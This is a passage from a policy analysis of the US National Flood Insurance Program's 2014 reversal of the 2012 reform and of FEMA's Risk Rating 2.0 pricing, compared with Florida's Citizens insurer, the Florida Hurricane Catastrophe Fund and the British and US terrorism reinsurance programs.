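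The House chose a more permanent change than the Senate's delay. On March 4 it passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act by 306 votes to 91, under a fast procedure that needed a two-thirds majority. The Senate passed it 72 to 22 on March 13, and Obama signed it on March 21, twenty and a half months after signing the 2012 reform. Logan Strother, in a 2017 article for the political science website Good Authority, put the interval at only 14 months, which is about the time between the first rate increases, in January 2013, and the second act. The larger October increases came less than six months before the second act.

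### The discounts that came back, and the new limits on increases

Congress refunded premiums to owners who had already paid the rates it was repealing. It restored grandfathering and let buyers inherit the discount on a main home. To help pay for this, it introduced the yearly surcharges of $25 and $250, which went into a reserve fund that the 2012 act had created. It also gave FEMA an official advocate for policyholders and permission to buy private reinsurance.

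Congress reversed the parts of the 2012 act that affected main homes and newly mapped areas, which covered far more policies than the parts it left in place. Premiums for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded buildings kept rising by 25 percent a year, and most of their owners now paid the $250 surcharge as well. Some accounts still call the change a repeal, including Horzempa's *Drowning in Debt*, which attributes it to political backlash.

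The limits on yearly increases have had the longest effect. The 2012 act had raised the cap on the average increase in each risk class from 10 to 20 percent a year. The 2014 act lowered that cap to 15 percent and limited the increase for any single policy to 18 percent, except for policies on the 25 percent schedule. It also required the remaining discounted rates to rise by at least 5 percent a year.

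The difference between these numbers adds up over time. Take the river house from the earlier example, where the owner pays $624 and the full-risk premium is $1,560. If the full-risk premium does not change:

- At 25 percent a year, the owner reaches the full price with the fifth increase, having underpaid by about $2,700 in total.
- At 15 percent, it takes seven increases, and the total underpayment is about $4,000.
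- At 5 percent, it takes nineteen increases, and the underpayment comes to about $10,600.

In practice full-risk premiums rise too, so the slower schedules take even longer. In October 2011, before either act, FEMA had already planned to raise discounted premiums by an average of 5.2 percent, so the new minimum required little more than FEMA had been doing on its own. The 2014 act kept the principle that discounts should eventually end, but it allowed such a long delay that few of the lawmakers would still be in office when they did.

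### Did voters only notice when the bills arrived?

Logan Strother (2017), in *Congress’ U-turn on flood insurance reform*, argues that officials and interested members could follow expert advice on the 2012 act because few people were watching when Congress passed it. Owners then learned from the act what they would pay, and Congress backed down by passing a second act. Most members who voted for the second act had also voted for the first. This is close to what Arnold's theory of traceable costs predicts. Political scientists usually expect reforms in the general interest to pass when the public is paying attention instead, and to erode slowly once it has stopped.

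His evidence is a count of stories about flood insurance in four newspapers, all in states where many people have NFIP policies. The average number per day rose sharply between the two acts and fell back in the year after the second. He also found that the debate in Congress changed. In 2012 Senator Carl Levin praised the bill because premiums would better reflect the true risk. By 2014 members were talking mostly about affordability, and Menendez wanted to "prevent sky-rocketing rate increases".

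The newspaper count is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of his four search terms were "Biggert-Waters" and "Grimm-Waters", names that did not exist for most of the first period, so the search was bound to find more stories later. The middle period also includes Sandy and the months when Congress debated the reversal, and newspapers cover debates in Congress whether or not voters started them. But the drop after March 2014 is harder to dismiss, because all four terms existed by then. It suggests that the fight over the premiums produced most of the attention.

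The 2012 vote fits his account fairly well. The flood insurance reform was part of a highway and student loan law, so a vote for the whole package is weak evidence of what members thought of the premiums. The 406 to 22 vote in 2011 was on flood insurance alone, and it shows that the reform had broad support while it was still abstract. *More talk little action* (2014), published by the insurance trade publication PropertyCasualty360, also reports that lawmakers reversed their position after hearing from constituents. FEMA gives the same reason in its history of the program.

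The June 2013 vote fits less neatly, because 281 members voted against the reform four months before the October increases. Most owners had yet to see a higher bill. Some had probably heard quotes from insurance agents or seen a draft map, and members from Louisiana had warned their colleagues about the increases. So Congress reacted to expected bills as well as actual ones. This is consistent with Arnold's theory, in which legislators consider what voters might come to resent. Lawmakers had failed to think ahead in 2012, perhaps because FEMA could not tell them how large the increases would be.

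### Hardship and bad maps as the other explanation

Perhaps Congress was right to change its mind, because the reform would have hurt people who could not pay. The sale rule could wipe out a family's savings, and nobody had measured the effect. The 2012 act treated affordability as an open question. Even some opponents of the reversal shared this concern. In *CFA Urges Representatives to Vote no on H.R. 3370* (2014), the Consumer Federation of America asked for risk-based rates along with protection from "huge, unaffordable rate increases".

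The pattern of relief partly supports this explanation. Relief went to people living in their main homes, who had the better claim to hardship. Owners of second homes, such as beach houses, still faced the 25 percent increases and got the largest surcharge. Strother says that many of the owners who lobbied came from relatively affluent coastal areas, but if their influence had decided the matter, owners of beach houses should have done better.

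But Congress restored the discount for every main home, whatever the owner earned. It could have limited the discount by income, and the Senate bill and the 2012 act both mentioned vouchers that depended on income. Congress asked FEMA for an affordability plan afterward, and FEMA produced one in 2018. Means-tested help would have left many middle-income and rich owners with a higher bill that they could trace to Congress, while the general discount left almost nobody with one. Concern about hardship seems to have decided which owners got relief, and fear of angry voters helps explain why they got it without a means test.

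Opponents of the increases also objected to the maps, with some justification. In May 2008 about 4 percent of counties had maps that FEMA had both fully updated and newly digitized, and GAO found that 94 percent relied on a mixture of old and new data. FEMA had modernized many more maps by 2013, but the accuracy of a full-risk premium still depended on the map and national averages behind it, and an owner could reasonably refuse to pay a $10,000 premium based on them.

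Bad maps could also understate the risk, though. Old maps often missed coastal erosion and new paving upstream, which both make floods worse, so an owner whose map is out of date may be paying too little. And if the maps had been the main problem, a temporary halt to rate increases would have been enough. The Senate bill proposed one, with rates rising again once FEMA had sound maps and an affordability plan. The act that passed told FEMA to improve its mapping, but it restored the discounts and let buyers inherit them regardless of how good the maps were.

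Strother's 2018 journal article gives another reason for the reversal. He argues in the abstract that a reform can fail when many people misunderstand what a program is for. Owners and many lawmakers thought the NFIP existed to provide affordable insurance, while experts thought it should also discourage people from building in dangerous places. A premium of $10,723 is not affordable, but it may discourage such building. Congress had given the program both purposes in 1968, so the owners were partly right.

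### Who voted for the reversal, and who gained

Coastal districts alone could not have produced the bill's 306 votes. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 91*, Democrats voted 180 to 5 for it and Republicans 126 to 86. The League of Conservation Voters, in *Undermining Flood Insurance Reform* (2014), counted a no vote as the pro-environment vote because cheap insurance encourages building on floodplains, but only five Democrats voted no. Heritage Action (2014), a conservative campaign group, also urged members to vote no, with more success, complaining that the program was over $24 billion in debt. The coalition that had helped pass the 2012 act still included environmentalists and free-market groups, but less than a quarter of the House voted with it.

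Strother points out that flood policyholders live along rivers and large streams all over the country, so nearly all members had some in their districts, which may explain the breadth of the vote. Party loyalty may explain much of the rest, since Waters was the senior Democrat on the committee responsible for flood insurance. No published study seems to have tested whether members with more discounted policies in their districts were more likely to vote yes, after allowing for party. Without such a study, we cannot tell from the vote totals how much of the support came from constituent pressure, vote trading between members, or sincere concern about hardship.

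Most of the 2014 act's benefit seems to have gone to people who owned houses in March 2014. Owners of main homes could sell them without the loss of value that the 2012 act had threatened, and grandfathered owners kept their old rates. Buyers gained less, because a discount that passes to the buyer raises the price of the house. The gains were probably largest near the sea. CBO found that premiums on the policies in force in August 2016 fell $1.4 billion short of expected costs, mainly because of coastal counties. That shortfall covers the whole program, including underpricing that began long before 2012, so it doesn't show how much the 2014 act added.

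## 2015 to 2026: property-level flood pricing and the fight over it

FEMA kept raising flood premiums after the 2014 reversal, by an average of 6 to 11 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, but it still did not know the full-risk premium for many buildings. On October 1, 2021, it began using a new method, Risk Rating 2.0, which calculates a full-risk premium for every building FEMA insures. Most premiums went up, and ten states sued. FEMA is still using the method five years later, whereas Congress undid much of the 2012 reform within 21 months.

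### What the old rates left out

The Congressional Research Service (2024) points out that FEMA's old pricing method considered only flooding from rivers and the sea and ignored the cost of rebuilding.

FEMA hurt owners of cheap houses by ignoring that cost. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 2021 FEMA charged 2.21 percent of the first $60,000 of building cover and 0.26 percent of the rest for a typical newer house in a high-risk zone with its floor at the expected flood level. Full cover on a $100,000 house therefore cost $1,430 a year, or 1.43 percent of its value. For a $250,000 house it cost $1,820, or 0.73 percent. The owner of a $5 million house also paid $1,820, because the program sells at most $250,000 of cover on a house. Yet the $5 million house is far more likely to use up its cover because, as GAO explains, damage to 5 percent of it comes to $250,000, while the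 $250,000 house would have to be a total loss to reach that amount.

Flood zones also caused pricing problems. FEMA official Maurstad told a court in *Maurstad declaration* that neighboring buildings with the same exposure had paid substantially different rates.

### From simulated floods to a premium

Risk Rating 2.0 relies on catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of disasters. A model generates thousands of possible floods, each with a yearly probability, and estimates how severe each would be at a given place. It then converts that severity into damage as a percentage of a building's value and applies the policy's deductible and limit.

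Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years of weather at the river house from the earlier examples. The river does $80,000 of damage in 100 of those years and $10,000 in another 400. Cloudbursts, which the old method ignored, do $6,000 of damage in 500 of the years. The total is $15 million, or $1,500 a year, compared with $1,200 from the river alone. With 30 percent added for expenses and catastrophe loading, the full-risk premium rises from $1,560 to $1,950.

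FEMA does not run a simulation for each customer. Its contractor, the actuarial firm Milliman, built a formula from many simulated results. Milliman (2021) used geographic data, the program's own policies and past claims as well as the models. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sort the country's single-family homes into "market baskets" of similar homes, and run them through the models.
2. Add up the average yearly losses for the whole program, then add expenses and a catastrophe loading. The total is what the program needs to collect.
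3. Divide that total among buildings according to features that predict losses, such as distance from water, elevation, foundation type and rebuilding cost.
4. Compare the modeled losses with actual claims from 1992 to mid-2018, and adjust.

Past claims, which had set the target for the discounted rates since 1981, now serve mainly as a check on the models.

FEMA used three commercial models. Forerunner's *Digging into Risk Rating 2.0's Methodology Documentation*, a software company's commentary, lists CoreLogic, KatRisk and AIR among the suppliers. FEMA also used Army Corps of Engineers data for land behind levees and federal weather data for storm surge, because it thought no single model was good enough everywhere. Collier and colleagues note that estimates can differ substantially between catastrophe models. GAO found that FEMA had generally followed actuarial standards, which supports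 the procedure but cannot show that the premium for any one house is right.

The change also removed one way for local pressure to lower premiums. Owners and towns used to have a financial reason to contest flood maps, because a lower-risk zone meant a cheaper policy. They can still appeal, and the map still determines who must buy insurance, but an appeal no longer changes the premium.

Some discounts still have little to do with risk. Policyholders in towns that do more than the program's minimum to manage floods get a discount of 5 to 45 percent, which other policyholders largely pay for. GAO found that only four of the 19 activities that earn this discount reduce potential damage to buildings already insured.

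### Who paid more and who paid less

FEMA predicted that premiums would immediately fall for 23 percent of policyholders and rise for 77 percent. GAO later put the share with decreases at about 19 percent. Many of the owners whose premiums fell had houses that would be cheap to rebuild. Most of the others would have paid more under the old method too, since FEMA had been raising rates every year and that method never lowered anyone's premium.

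By December 2022 the median policyholder paid $689 a year including fees, and the median full-risk figure was $1,288. GAO counted how far each policy still had to rise, leaving out the 11 percent that FEMA had not yet repriced:

| Increase still needed | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,144,026 | 34% |
| 1 to 49 percent | 705,376 | 21% |
| 50 to 99 percent | 479,756 | 14% |
| 100 to 199 percent | 493,459 | 15% |
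| 200 to 299 percent | 227,215 | 7% |
| 300 percent or more | 316,936 | 9% |

So 66 percent of policies were below the full-risk price, whereas in September 2021, under the old method, FEMA had thought that only 22 percent were. If FEMA's new estimates are about right, owners who had been underpaying without anyone knowing it outnumbered those receiving an acknowledged discount by roughly two to one. That is strong evidence that poor estimates, as well as open subsidies, kept flood premiums low.

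Flood insurance had been most underpriced along the Gulf Coast. Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas hold 61 percent of all policies, and all five are among the states that need the largest premium increases.

### The caps and the $27 billion shortfall

FEMA now knows the full price but cannot charge it to most existing customers. The limits that Congress set on premium increases in 2014 still apply, and for about 85 percent of policies the limit is 18 percent a year. GAO gives the example of an owner who had been paying $1,017 and whose full-risk premium is $2,200. FEMA can charge only $1,200 in the first year, a $1,000 discount. New customers pay the full price at once. FEMA also capped the premium for a main single-family home at $12,125 in the first year. The highest bill under the old method had been $45,925.

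GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies would reach the full price by 2037 and nearly all by 2049. Until then, the program would collect $26.7 billion less than it would at full prices, including $2.7 billion less in 2023. These dollar figures exclude the roughly 30 percent of each premium that goes to the private companies that sell and service most of the policies.

The shortfall depends heavily on the annual cap. With a cap of 25 percent for everyone, it would be $18 billion and the transition would take 11 years. With a cap of 9 percent, which members of Congress have proposed, it would be $69 billion and the transition would take 34 years. Changing GAO's assumptions about inflation or climate change moved the shortfall by less than $1 billion.

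GAO assumed every owner would keep their policy. If 6 percent of those still on a discount dropped their policies each year, the shortfall would fall to $19 billion, though some of those former policyholders would then need federal relief after a flood. GAO asked FEMA to publish a yearly actuarial report with updated projections, and as of September 2025 FEMA expected to release the first one in March 2026.

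### Customers who left

The program had 5.11 million policies at the start of 2019 and 4.77 million at the end of 2022. It lost about 5,000 policies a month in the 33 months before Risk Rating 2.0 (165,000 in total) and nearly 12,000 a month in the 15 months after (175,000 in total). The faster decline is consistent with studies cited by GAO, which found that people buy less flood insurance when it costs more. But other household costs were also rising quickly in 2022, and some owners may have switched to private insurers, so the new prices may not account for all of the change.

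In an October 2026 review, GAO counted 4.5 million NFIP policies, down from 5.5 million in 2010, and found that growth in private coverage had offset the decline. Private companies held 14 percent of all flood policies in 2025, so leaving the program did not always mean going uninsured. But 86 percent of high-risk properties had no NFIP policy in April 2026, and GAO thinks people buy one mainly because their mortgage requires it.

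### Five years of opposition

FEMA began developing Risk Rating 2.0 during Trump's first term and planned to launch it in October 2020, a month before the presidential election. Trump delayed it by a year, according to *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026). Whatever the reason, the delay meant that no owner received a higher bill under the new method before the election. The Biden administration launched it.

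On June 1, 2023, Louisiana sued FEMA, joined by Florida, Idaho, Kentucky, Mississippi, Montana, North Dakota, South Carolina, Texas, Virginia and several local governments. They argued that the new prices conflict with the program's purpose of offering insurance at reasonable rates, and that FEMA had not followed the required public comment procedure. Louisiana has about 400,000 policies, many of them in low- and middle-income areas near the coast, and some owners there face increases of thousands of dollars. Idaho, Montana and North Dakota together have about 14,000 policies, or 0.3 percent of the program's total. They probably joined more because of party or distrust of federal agencies than because of pressure from policyholders.

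Bill Cassidy, who had sponsored the June 2013 House vote against the earlier reform, made a similar case as a senator. In *A Primer on the National Flood Insurance Program*, he argues that FEMA exceeded its authority and gave too little weight to affordability, which Congress had made one of the program's purposes. According to meeting papers from NAIC (2024), the association of state insurance regulators, he also demands in the paper that FEMA roll back Risk Rating 2.0 and make no similar change without approval from Congress.

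A federal judge refused the Biden administration's request to dismiss the states' suit in 2024. In late July 2026 Trump's Justice Department asked again, in a 126-page filing that repeated many of the earlier arguments. This time it could also cite a May 2026 report from the FEMA Review Council, which Trump had created to evaluate the agency. The report recommended that FEMA "continue implementation of Risk Rating 2.0", although four of the council's 12 members came from states that were suing. But the council also proposed revising the flood maps and rating methods and encouraging private companies to take over policies (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). Both sides in the lawsuit were due to file briefs in November 2026.

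Meanwhile Congress has avoided any lasting decision about the program. In October 2017 it canceled $16 billion of the program's debt so that FEMA could pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The program borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025, bringing its debt to $22.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). Without the cancellation it would have owed $38.5 billion, above its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion. GAO calculated in 2023 that repaying the debt over 30 years, given the expected shortfalls, would take about $1.9 billion a year, which would have required a 60 percent surcharge on every policy in the first year. GAO considers repayment unlikely.

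The program's last long-term authorization ended in September 2017, and Congress has since passed 36 short extensions. When the government shut down in October 2025, the authorization lapsed for 43 days. During the lapse, FEMA could not sell or renew policies, and the amount it could borrow for claims dropped from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. The current extension runs through December 11, 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' notice *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

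### Why this repricing has lasted

Collier and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Congress had not rolled back Risk Rating 2.0 despite members' objections. It probably helped that FEMA adopted the new method under powers it already had, so no member of Congress had to vote for it and members can blame FEMA when constituents complain. Congress had ordered the 2012 increases by statute, so members could be blamed for them and were expected to fix them.

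The need for a new law cannot be the whole reason the new prices have survived. Opponents have needed one since 2021, but they also needed one in 2014 and got it. Congress could have added a clause suspending the new prices to any of the short extensions, much as it used the January 2014 spending law to stop FEMA from ending grandfathering. Members evidently did not want a rollback enough to do so.

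The caps help explain why. In early 2021 the average premium for policies under the 18 percent limit was about $730, so it could rise by at most $131 in a year. Under the 2012 act, the buyer of a low-lying house could face a $9,500 increase at once. According to FEMA's figures, premiums for 75 percent of primary homes would have risen by more than 18 percent without a limit. Because buyers can now inherit the seller's discount, the new method has not suddenly wiped out the value of people's homes.

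The 2014 reversal partly supports this explanation. Congress repealed the sudden jump in premiums when a house was sold but kept the 25 percent yearly increases, so voters seem to tolerate a steady rise better than a sudden one. But Congress also canceled the increases phased in over five years on grandfathered houses, so both the speed of an increase and who paid it mattered.

Lower premiums for some owners probably mattered less. About 19 percent of policies, more than 900,000, became cheaper, and a rollback might raise those premiums again. Defenders can also argue that the method is fairer to people with modest houses, which was harder to argue about the 2012 act. But there is little sign that the owners whose premiums fell have organized, and most policies are in the Gulf states, where the increases are largest.

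Budget pressure now gives the pricing method some political support. Chad Berginnis, who heads the Association of State Floodplain Managers, told Frank that the administration's defense of the method fits Trump's view that the program costs the federal government too much. But debt alone does not protect a price increase. The program owed about $24 billion when Congress reversed the 2012 reform, slightly more than it owed in 2025. Budget pressure may work better now because FEMA can calculate the full price of every policy. That let GAO estimate that a 9 percent cap would cost about $42 billion more than the present caps, a figure nobody could have given Congress in 2014.

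On this evidence, the slow schedule and the lack of a vote in Congress did most to protect Risk Rating 2.0. The schedule also produces the $26.7 billion shortfall, so the reform has lasted partly because it leaves most premiums too low for years.

The fight could still get worse. With yearly increases capped at 18 percent, a premium that has to quadruple needs nine increases to reach its full price, even if that price stays the same. About 317,000 policies had to at least quadruple. Their owners will be getting higher bills into the 2030s, and Congress can lower the cap at any time.

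### What the program has achieved

The low premiums have also helped the program give millions of households flood cover that few private companies would sell. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that flood insurance reduces the financial damage from a flood and helps local housing markets.

The building rules that towns must adopt have probably done more. FEMA estimates that they prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood losses a year, close to the $2.7 billion shortfall that GAO estimated for 2023. Studies cited by Collier and colleagues also find that the rules reduce losses and steer some building away from risky land. But enforcement is patchy, and reviews for FEMA estimated that only 58 to 70 percent of buildings fully complied.

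These benefits are a reason to keep the program, but a weaker reason to keep its prices low. Congress discounted insurance for existing buildings in 1968 partly so that towns would join and accept the rules, and 91 percent of the communities FEMA has identified as flood-prone now take part. A town might leave if insurance became too expensive, but mortgages in high-risk zones generally require flood cover, and private cover is scarce in many places. Low prices also work against the rules by making it cheaper to live on a floodplain. The same research finds that owners invest more in protecting their homes where the program does charge for risk.

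### Help that shows up in the budget

Full-risk prices will be hard for many households to pay. GAO estimated that in ten states the typical full-risk premium will take at least 2 percent of household income. It thinks caps on premium increases are a poor remedy, because they help households regardless of need and the help disappears as premiums rise.

GAO has estimated the cost of its alternative, in which everyone pays the full price immediately and Congress openly funds means-tested aid. In one version, people below an income limit get aid for the part of their premium above 1 or 2 percent of household income. An owner with an income of $40,000 and a premium of $900 would pay $400 under the 1 percent rule, and the government would pay $500. Depending on the limits, this would cost $585 million to $2 billion in the first year and help 470,000 to 1.6 million policyholders. Another version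 takes 40 to 80 percent off the premium, with the biggest discounts for the poorest. The same owner would pay $180, and the program would cost about $1.3 billion.

GAO compared these sums with the $3.9 billion it expected discounted premiums to cost in 2023, a figure that seems to include the share kept by the companies that sell the policies. The comparison makes aid look somewhat better than it should, because GAO estimated the cost of aid only for single-family primary residences that already had a policy, while the caps help owners of every kind. The cost of the caps also shrinks as premiums catch up, but aid would continue. At $1.3 billion a year, aid would take 20 to 30 years to cost as much as the whole capped transition. Even so, the money would go to people who need it, and Congress would have to approve it in public.

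In May 2022, the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for means-tested aid and for yearly payments, like those Congress planned in 1968, to cover the premium shortfall. GAO reported that, as of February 2026, Congress had passed no law on aid or on any of GAO's other suggestions to it. Switching to aid would immediately end the discount for every owner above the income limit, and those owners could look up how their representatives had voted.

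## 1993 to 2026: hurricane and terrorism insurers compared

Flood insurance could be a special case, since the federal government sells it directly to voters and Congress has had more than fifty years to interfere with the price. Comparing two pairs of programs can help test this. Florida runs one company that insures homeowners and a separate fund that reinsures insurance companies. Both are overseen by the same legislature and exposed to the same hurricanes. Britain and the United States both back terrorism insurance for businesses, but only Britain charges for the guarantee.

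### Florida freezes its own insurer's prices

The Florida legislature created Citizens Property Insurance Corporation in 2002 to insure owners who could not find private cover. The 2005 hurricane season left it with a $1.7 billion deficit, according to Claims Journal's *Fla.’s Citizens Insurance Seeks 2% Policyholder Surcharge* (2006). Lawmakers put in $715 million of state tax money, and insured homeowners across Florida, including customers of private companies, paid a 2.5 percent surcharge. The state regulator estimated that the surcharge would have been closer to 11 percent without the tax money (Insurance Journal, 2006).

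In 2006 the legislature tried to make Citizens charge enough to avoid another deficit. From March 2007 its premiums would have to cover the cost of reinsurance against a loss expected about once in 100 years. For the riskiest coastal areas the standard would start at 70 years and rise to 100 by 2009. Even with this phase-in, the rule would have raised average premiums there by 56.5 percent, according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property Insurance Legislation Enacted from 2006 to 2008*. The legislature repealed it in January 2007, before it took effect. In the same special session it canceled a rate increase that had begun on January 1 and averaged 23.1 percent for coastal homeowners. It also ordered refunds and froze Citizens' rates for the rest of the year, and two later laws extended the freeze to January 2010.

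Charlie Crist had won the governorship in 2006 largely by promising to lower homeowners' premiums. According to PropertyCasualty360's *homeowners bill of rights or bill of goods* (2008), a hurricane season without significant losses then left lawmakers with no compelling reason to change course. The first extension of the freeze passed the House 106 to 10 and the Senate unanimously. When insurance lobbyists groaned, Crist replied, "Tough. It's a new day in this place," Claims Journal reported. A year later Marco Rubio, then speaker of the Florida House, said it might be "very politically difficult" to end the freeze, according to a news report in Colodny Fass' *Senate bill pressures home insurers*. Private insurers, which compete with Citizens, had good reason to want it to charge more, but their lobbying had little influence against that many homeowners.

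### Caps, and a gap that lasted fifteen years

A "glide path" replaced the freeze, limiting increases to 10 percent a year for any one policyholder until rates covered the risk (Colodny Fass, *Senate Property Insurance Package Staff Summary*). In 2010 Citizens' actuaries calculated that homeowners' rates needed to rise by 55.9 percent, but the company proposed 10.2 percent because of the cap (Insurance Journal, *Florida Citizens' Rate Increases Way Below Actuaries' Indications*, 2010). Before that increase, the average homeowner was paying about 64 percent of the price the actuaries had calculated.

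Twelve years later the gap was wider. In early 2022, Citizens' homeowners premiums would have had to rise by more than 91 percent to reach the indicated price, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so the average premium was about half of that price. The legislature had by then agreed to raise the cap on annual increases by one percentage point a year, to 15 percent in 2026. If every premium had risen by the maximum and the indicated price had not changed, premiums would have reached that price in 2027. Citizens' chief actuary, Brian Donovan, told The Capitolist that the rates were "artificially low because of the glide path".

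Florida law sets contradictory requirements for Citizens Property Insurance. According to *Citizens Releases 2025 Rate Media Kit* (2024), the company must charge rates that cover the risk and do not undercut private insurers, but it must also obey a cap on rate increases. For 2025 the cap was 14 percent for main homes and up to 50 percent for other homes. Congress made a similar distinction in flood insurance, where second homes kept the 25 percent increases after 2014. Owners who live in the state all year are presumably more likely to vote there.

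The low price also made Citizens much bigger. Ten Florida insurers failed during the property insurance crisis and private rates soared, so property owners moved to Citizens, the one company whose rate increases were limited by law. By September 2023 it had more than 1.4 million policies and was by far the largest property insurer in the state, according to Rabb (2026), *Florida Citizens’ CEO Cerio to Step Down in January*.

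A fall in the cost of claims, along with several years of capped increases, finally closed most of the gap. In December 2022 the legislature ended two practices that insurers blamed for runaway lawsuits. One made an insurer that lost in court pay the homeowner's legal fees, while a homeowner who lost did not have to pay the insurer's. The other let contractors take over a homeowner's claim. For 2025 the indicated increase was about 25 percent, and it would have been 41 percent without the legal changes (Insurance Journal, *Florida Citizens Board Votes to Raise Rates 14% But Costs Are Down*, 2024). In December 2025 Citizens asked for a 2.6 percent cut. The following month Governor Ron DeSantis announced an average cut of 8.7 percent (Araullo, *Florida’s Citizens Property Insurance announces 8.7% average rate cut*, 2026).

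The deeper cut may simply reflect falling legal costs. Citizens' president had told his board that regulators might cut prices by more than the company asked. But governors announce price cuts, and in 2010 the company had to propose the increase itself.

Private insurers have since taken back most of the customers. Citizens had 336,000 policies in March 2026 (Citizens Property Insurance, *Citizens’ 2026 Multiperil Rates to Drop Statewide*, 2026) and 196,000 by early December (Sczesny, *Citizens CEO Tim Cerio to step down as insurer’s policy count falls*, 2026). Its commercial rates were still below the indicated price at the end of 2025. So a legislature raised a visible price to roughly match the risk, at least for many homeowners, but it took fifteen years and depended on making the risk cheaper to insure.

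### Who pays when Citizens runs short

The legislature also changed who would pay for the low prices. Until 2007 Citizens could recover a deficit only from property insurance customers, who paid about $8.2 billion a year in premiums. The January 2007 law added car insurance and most other lines, which raised the premium base to $35 billion. This cut the cost of a $1 billion deficit from 12 percent of a year's premiums to less than 3 percent.

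Today Citizens' own customers pay first, through a single surcharge of up to 15 percent. If a deficit remains, nearly everyone with a property or casualty policy pays up to 10 percent a year until it is gone (Citizens Property Insurance's *Combined Assessments and Surcharge Amounts* (2023)). This includes people who insure only a car, a boat or a pet (Citizens Property Insurance's *Assessments*).

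Making customers pay first recovers little of what they saved. A homeowner who pays $3,000 when the indicated price is 25 percent higher, or $3,750, saves $750 a year but faces a one-time surcharge of at most $450. After that, the homeowner pays the same percentage as a driver in Orlando who never had a discount. Florida makes this cost easier to trace than the NFIP's debt because insurers must list any assessment on the renewal notice, but the notice arrives after the hurricane, when it is easy to blame the storm.

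### How the Hurricane Catastrophe Fund sets its price

Florida set up the Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew. Companies that insure homes in the state must buy reinsurance from it, choosing to have 45, 75 or 90 percent of their losses within a certain range covered. The Fund's consultant, Paragon, has calculated the premium in the same basic way since 1995. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) sets out the steps:

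1. Add up the property that 137 insurers cover, by ZIP code, type of building and deductible, and project it a year ahead. For 2026 the total is $3.8 trillion.
2. Run this property through six hurricane models that a state commission has approved. Some of them simulate 50,000 years of storms, and one simulates 300,000.
3. Count only the losses the Fund would bear. In 2026 insurers together keep roughly the first $11.9 billion of a major storm, and the Fund pays its share above that, up to $17 billion for the year.
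4. Rank the six estimates of average annual loss from lowest to highest, and give them weights of 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent.
5. Add 5 percent for types of cover that the models leave out, then running costs, the cost of money borrowed in advance, and a 25 percent "cash build-up" charge required by law.
6. Divide the total among ZIP codes and types of building. The most dangerous territory pays about 35 times the rate of the safest.

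The weights in the fourth step limit the influence of any outlying model. Suppose the six models put the Fund's average annual loss at $600 million, $700 million, $900 million, $1 billion, $1.2 billion and $2 billion, which gives a weighted figure of $985 million. If the highest estimate doubled to $4 billion, the weighted figure would rise by 10 percent, while a simple average would rise by 31 percent. If the lowest estimate fell to zero, the weighted figure would drop by only $30 million. An insurer that wanted a lower price would therefore gain little by promoting one optimistic model. However, if the most pessimistic model is right, the Fund charges far too little.

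Insurers' payments to the Fund for 2026 total $1.35 billion, or about 35 cents per $1,000 of insured value, which is about $142 for $400,000 of cover. Homeowners are not billed directly, because insurers recover the cost through their own premiums.

Lawmakers have still interfered. In January 2007, in the session that froze Citizens' rates, the legislature repealed the 25 percent cash build-up charge it had introduced a year earlier, cutting what insurers would otherwise have paid by a fifth. It also let insurers buy up to $12 billion of extra cover and required them to pass the savings on to homeowners. The Fund charges no other margin for risk, as Collier and colleagues note, so this charge is its nearest equivalent to a catastrophe loading. Lawmakers therefore removed the part of the price meant for very bad years but kept the part that covers modeled losses. The difference would not have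 shown in a year without a great hurricane. The 25 percent charge is back in force.

The Fund also limits price changes. Paragon holds the rate change for each type of building to no more than 15 percent a year by moving costs between types. This leaves the total to be collected unchanged, whereas Citizens' caps reduced it.

The Fund's low profile probably doesn't explain all of this. Insurers have little reason to fight its price, because the Fund pays no federal tax, needs no profit and usually charges less than private reinsurers. Collier and colleagues report that 90 percent of insurers chose the most cover available. The Fund also promises to pay only up to $17 billion, or whatever it can raise if that is less, which leaves the most extreme and least predictable losses to others. If it runs short, it issues bonds and repays them through assessments on most property and casualty premiums,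 of up to 6 percent for one season and 10 percent in total (Florida Office of Insurance Regulation, 2012), so it can pass part of the bill to drivers, as Citizens can.

### Britain charges for its terrorism guarantee

Bombings by the Provisional IRA in the early 1990s led British insurers to stop covering commercial property against terrorism. In 1993 the government and insurers set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its members. Membership is voluntary, and members pay according to the postcode of each property they insure, so cover in central London can cost more than cover in a small town.

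According to Collier and colleagues, Pool Re's members were responsible in 2022 for the first £260 million of losses from an attack. Pool Re's reserves and private reinsurance would pay the next losses, up to about £9.5 billion. Beyond that, the Treasury would lend without limit, and Pool Re would repay the loan over the following years. Pool Re has paid £1.25 billion in claims from 17 attacks and £1.4 billion to the Treasury for the guarantee.

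That averages about £44 million a year since 1993. It would be a fair price, before any margin for risk, if the Treasury expected to lose £10 billion about once every 230 years. The Treasury would be lending the money, so its true cost may be lower, but nobody has the data to say whether £44 million is right. Officials can at least raise or lower the figure as their view of the threat changes.

### The United States gives its guarantee away

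After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers also withdrew from terrorism cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers that sell commercial property and casualty policies must offer terrorism cover. They may charge for it, and the federal government reinsures them for free. The program covers attacks with at least $200 million of insured losses, up to a total of $100 billion. No attack has reached the threshold.

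Suppose an insurer has a deductible of $200 million and must pay 20 percent of losses above it. If its insured losses from an attack total $700 million, the insurer pays $200 million plus $100 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. The government must then recover most of that money through a tax on all commercial policyholders, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. A hardware store in Ohio would help pay for the damage from an attack on Manhattan, much as American nuclear operators would share the cost of another company's accident.

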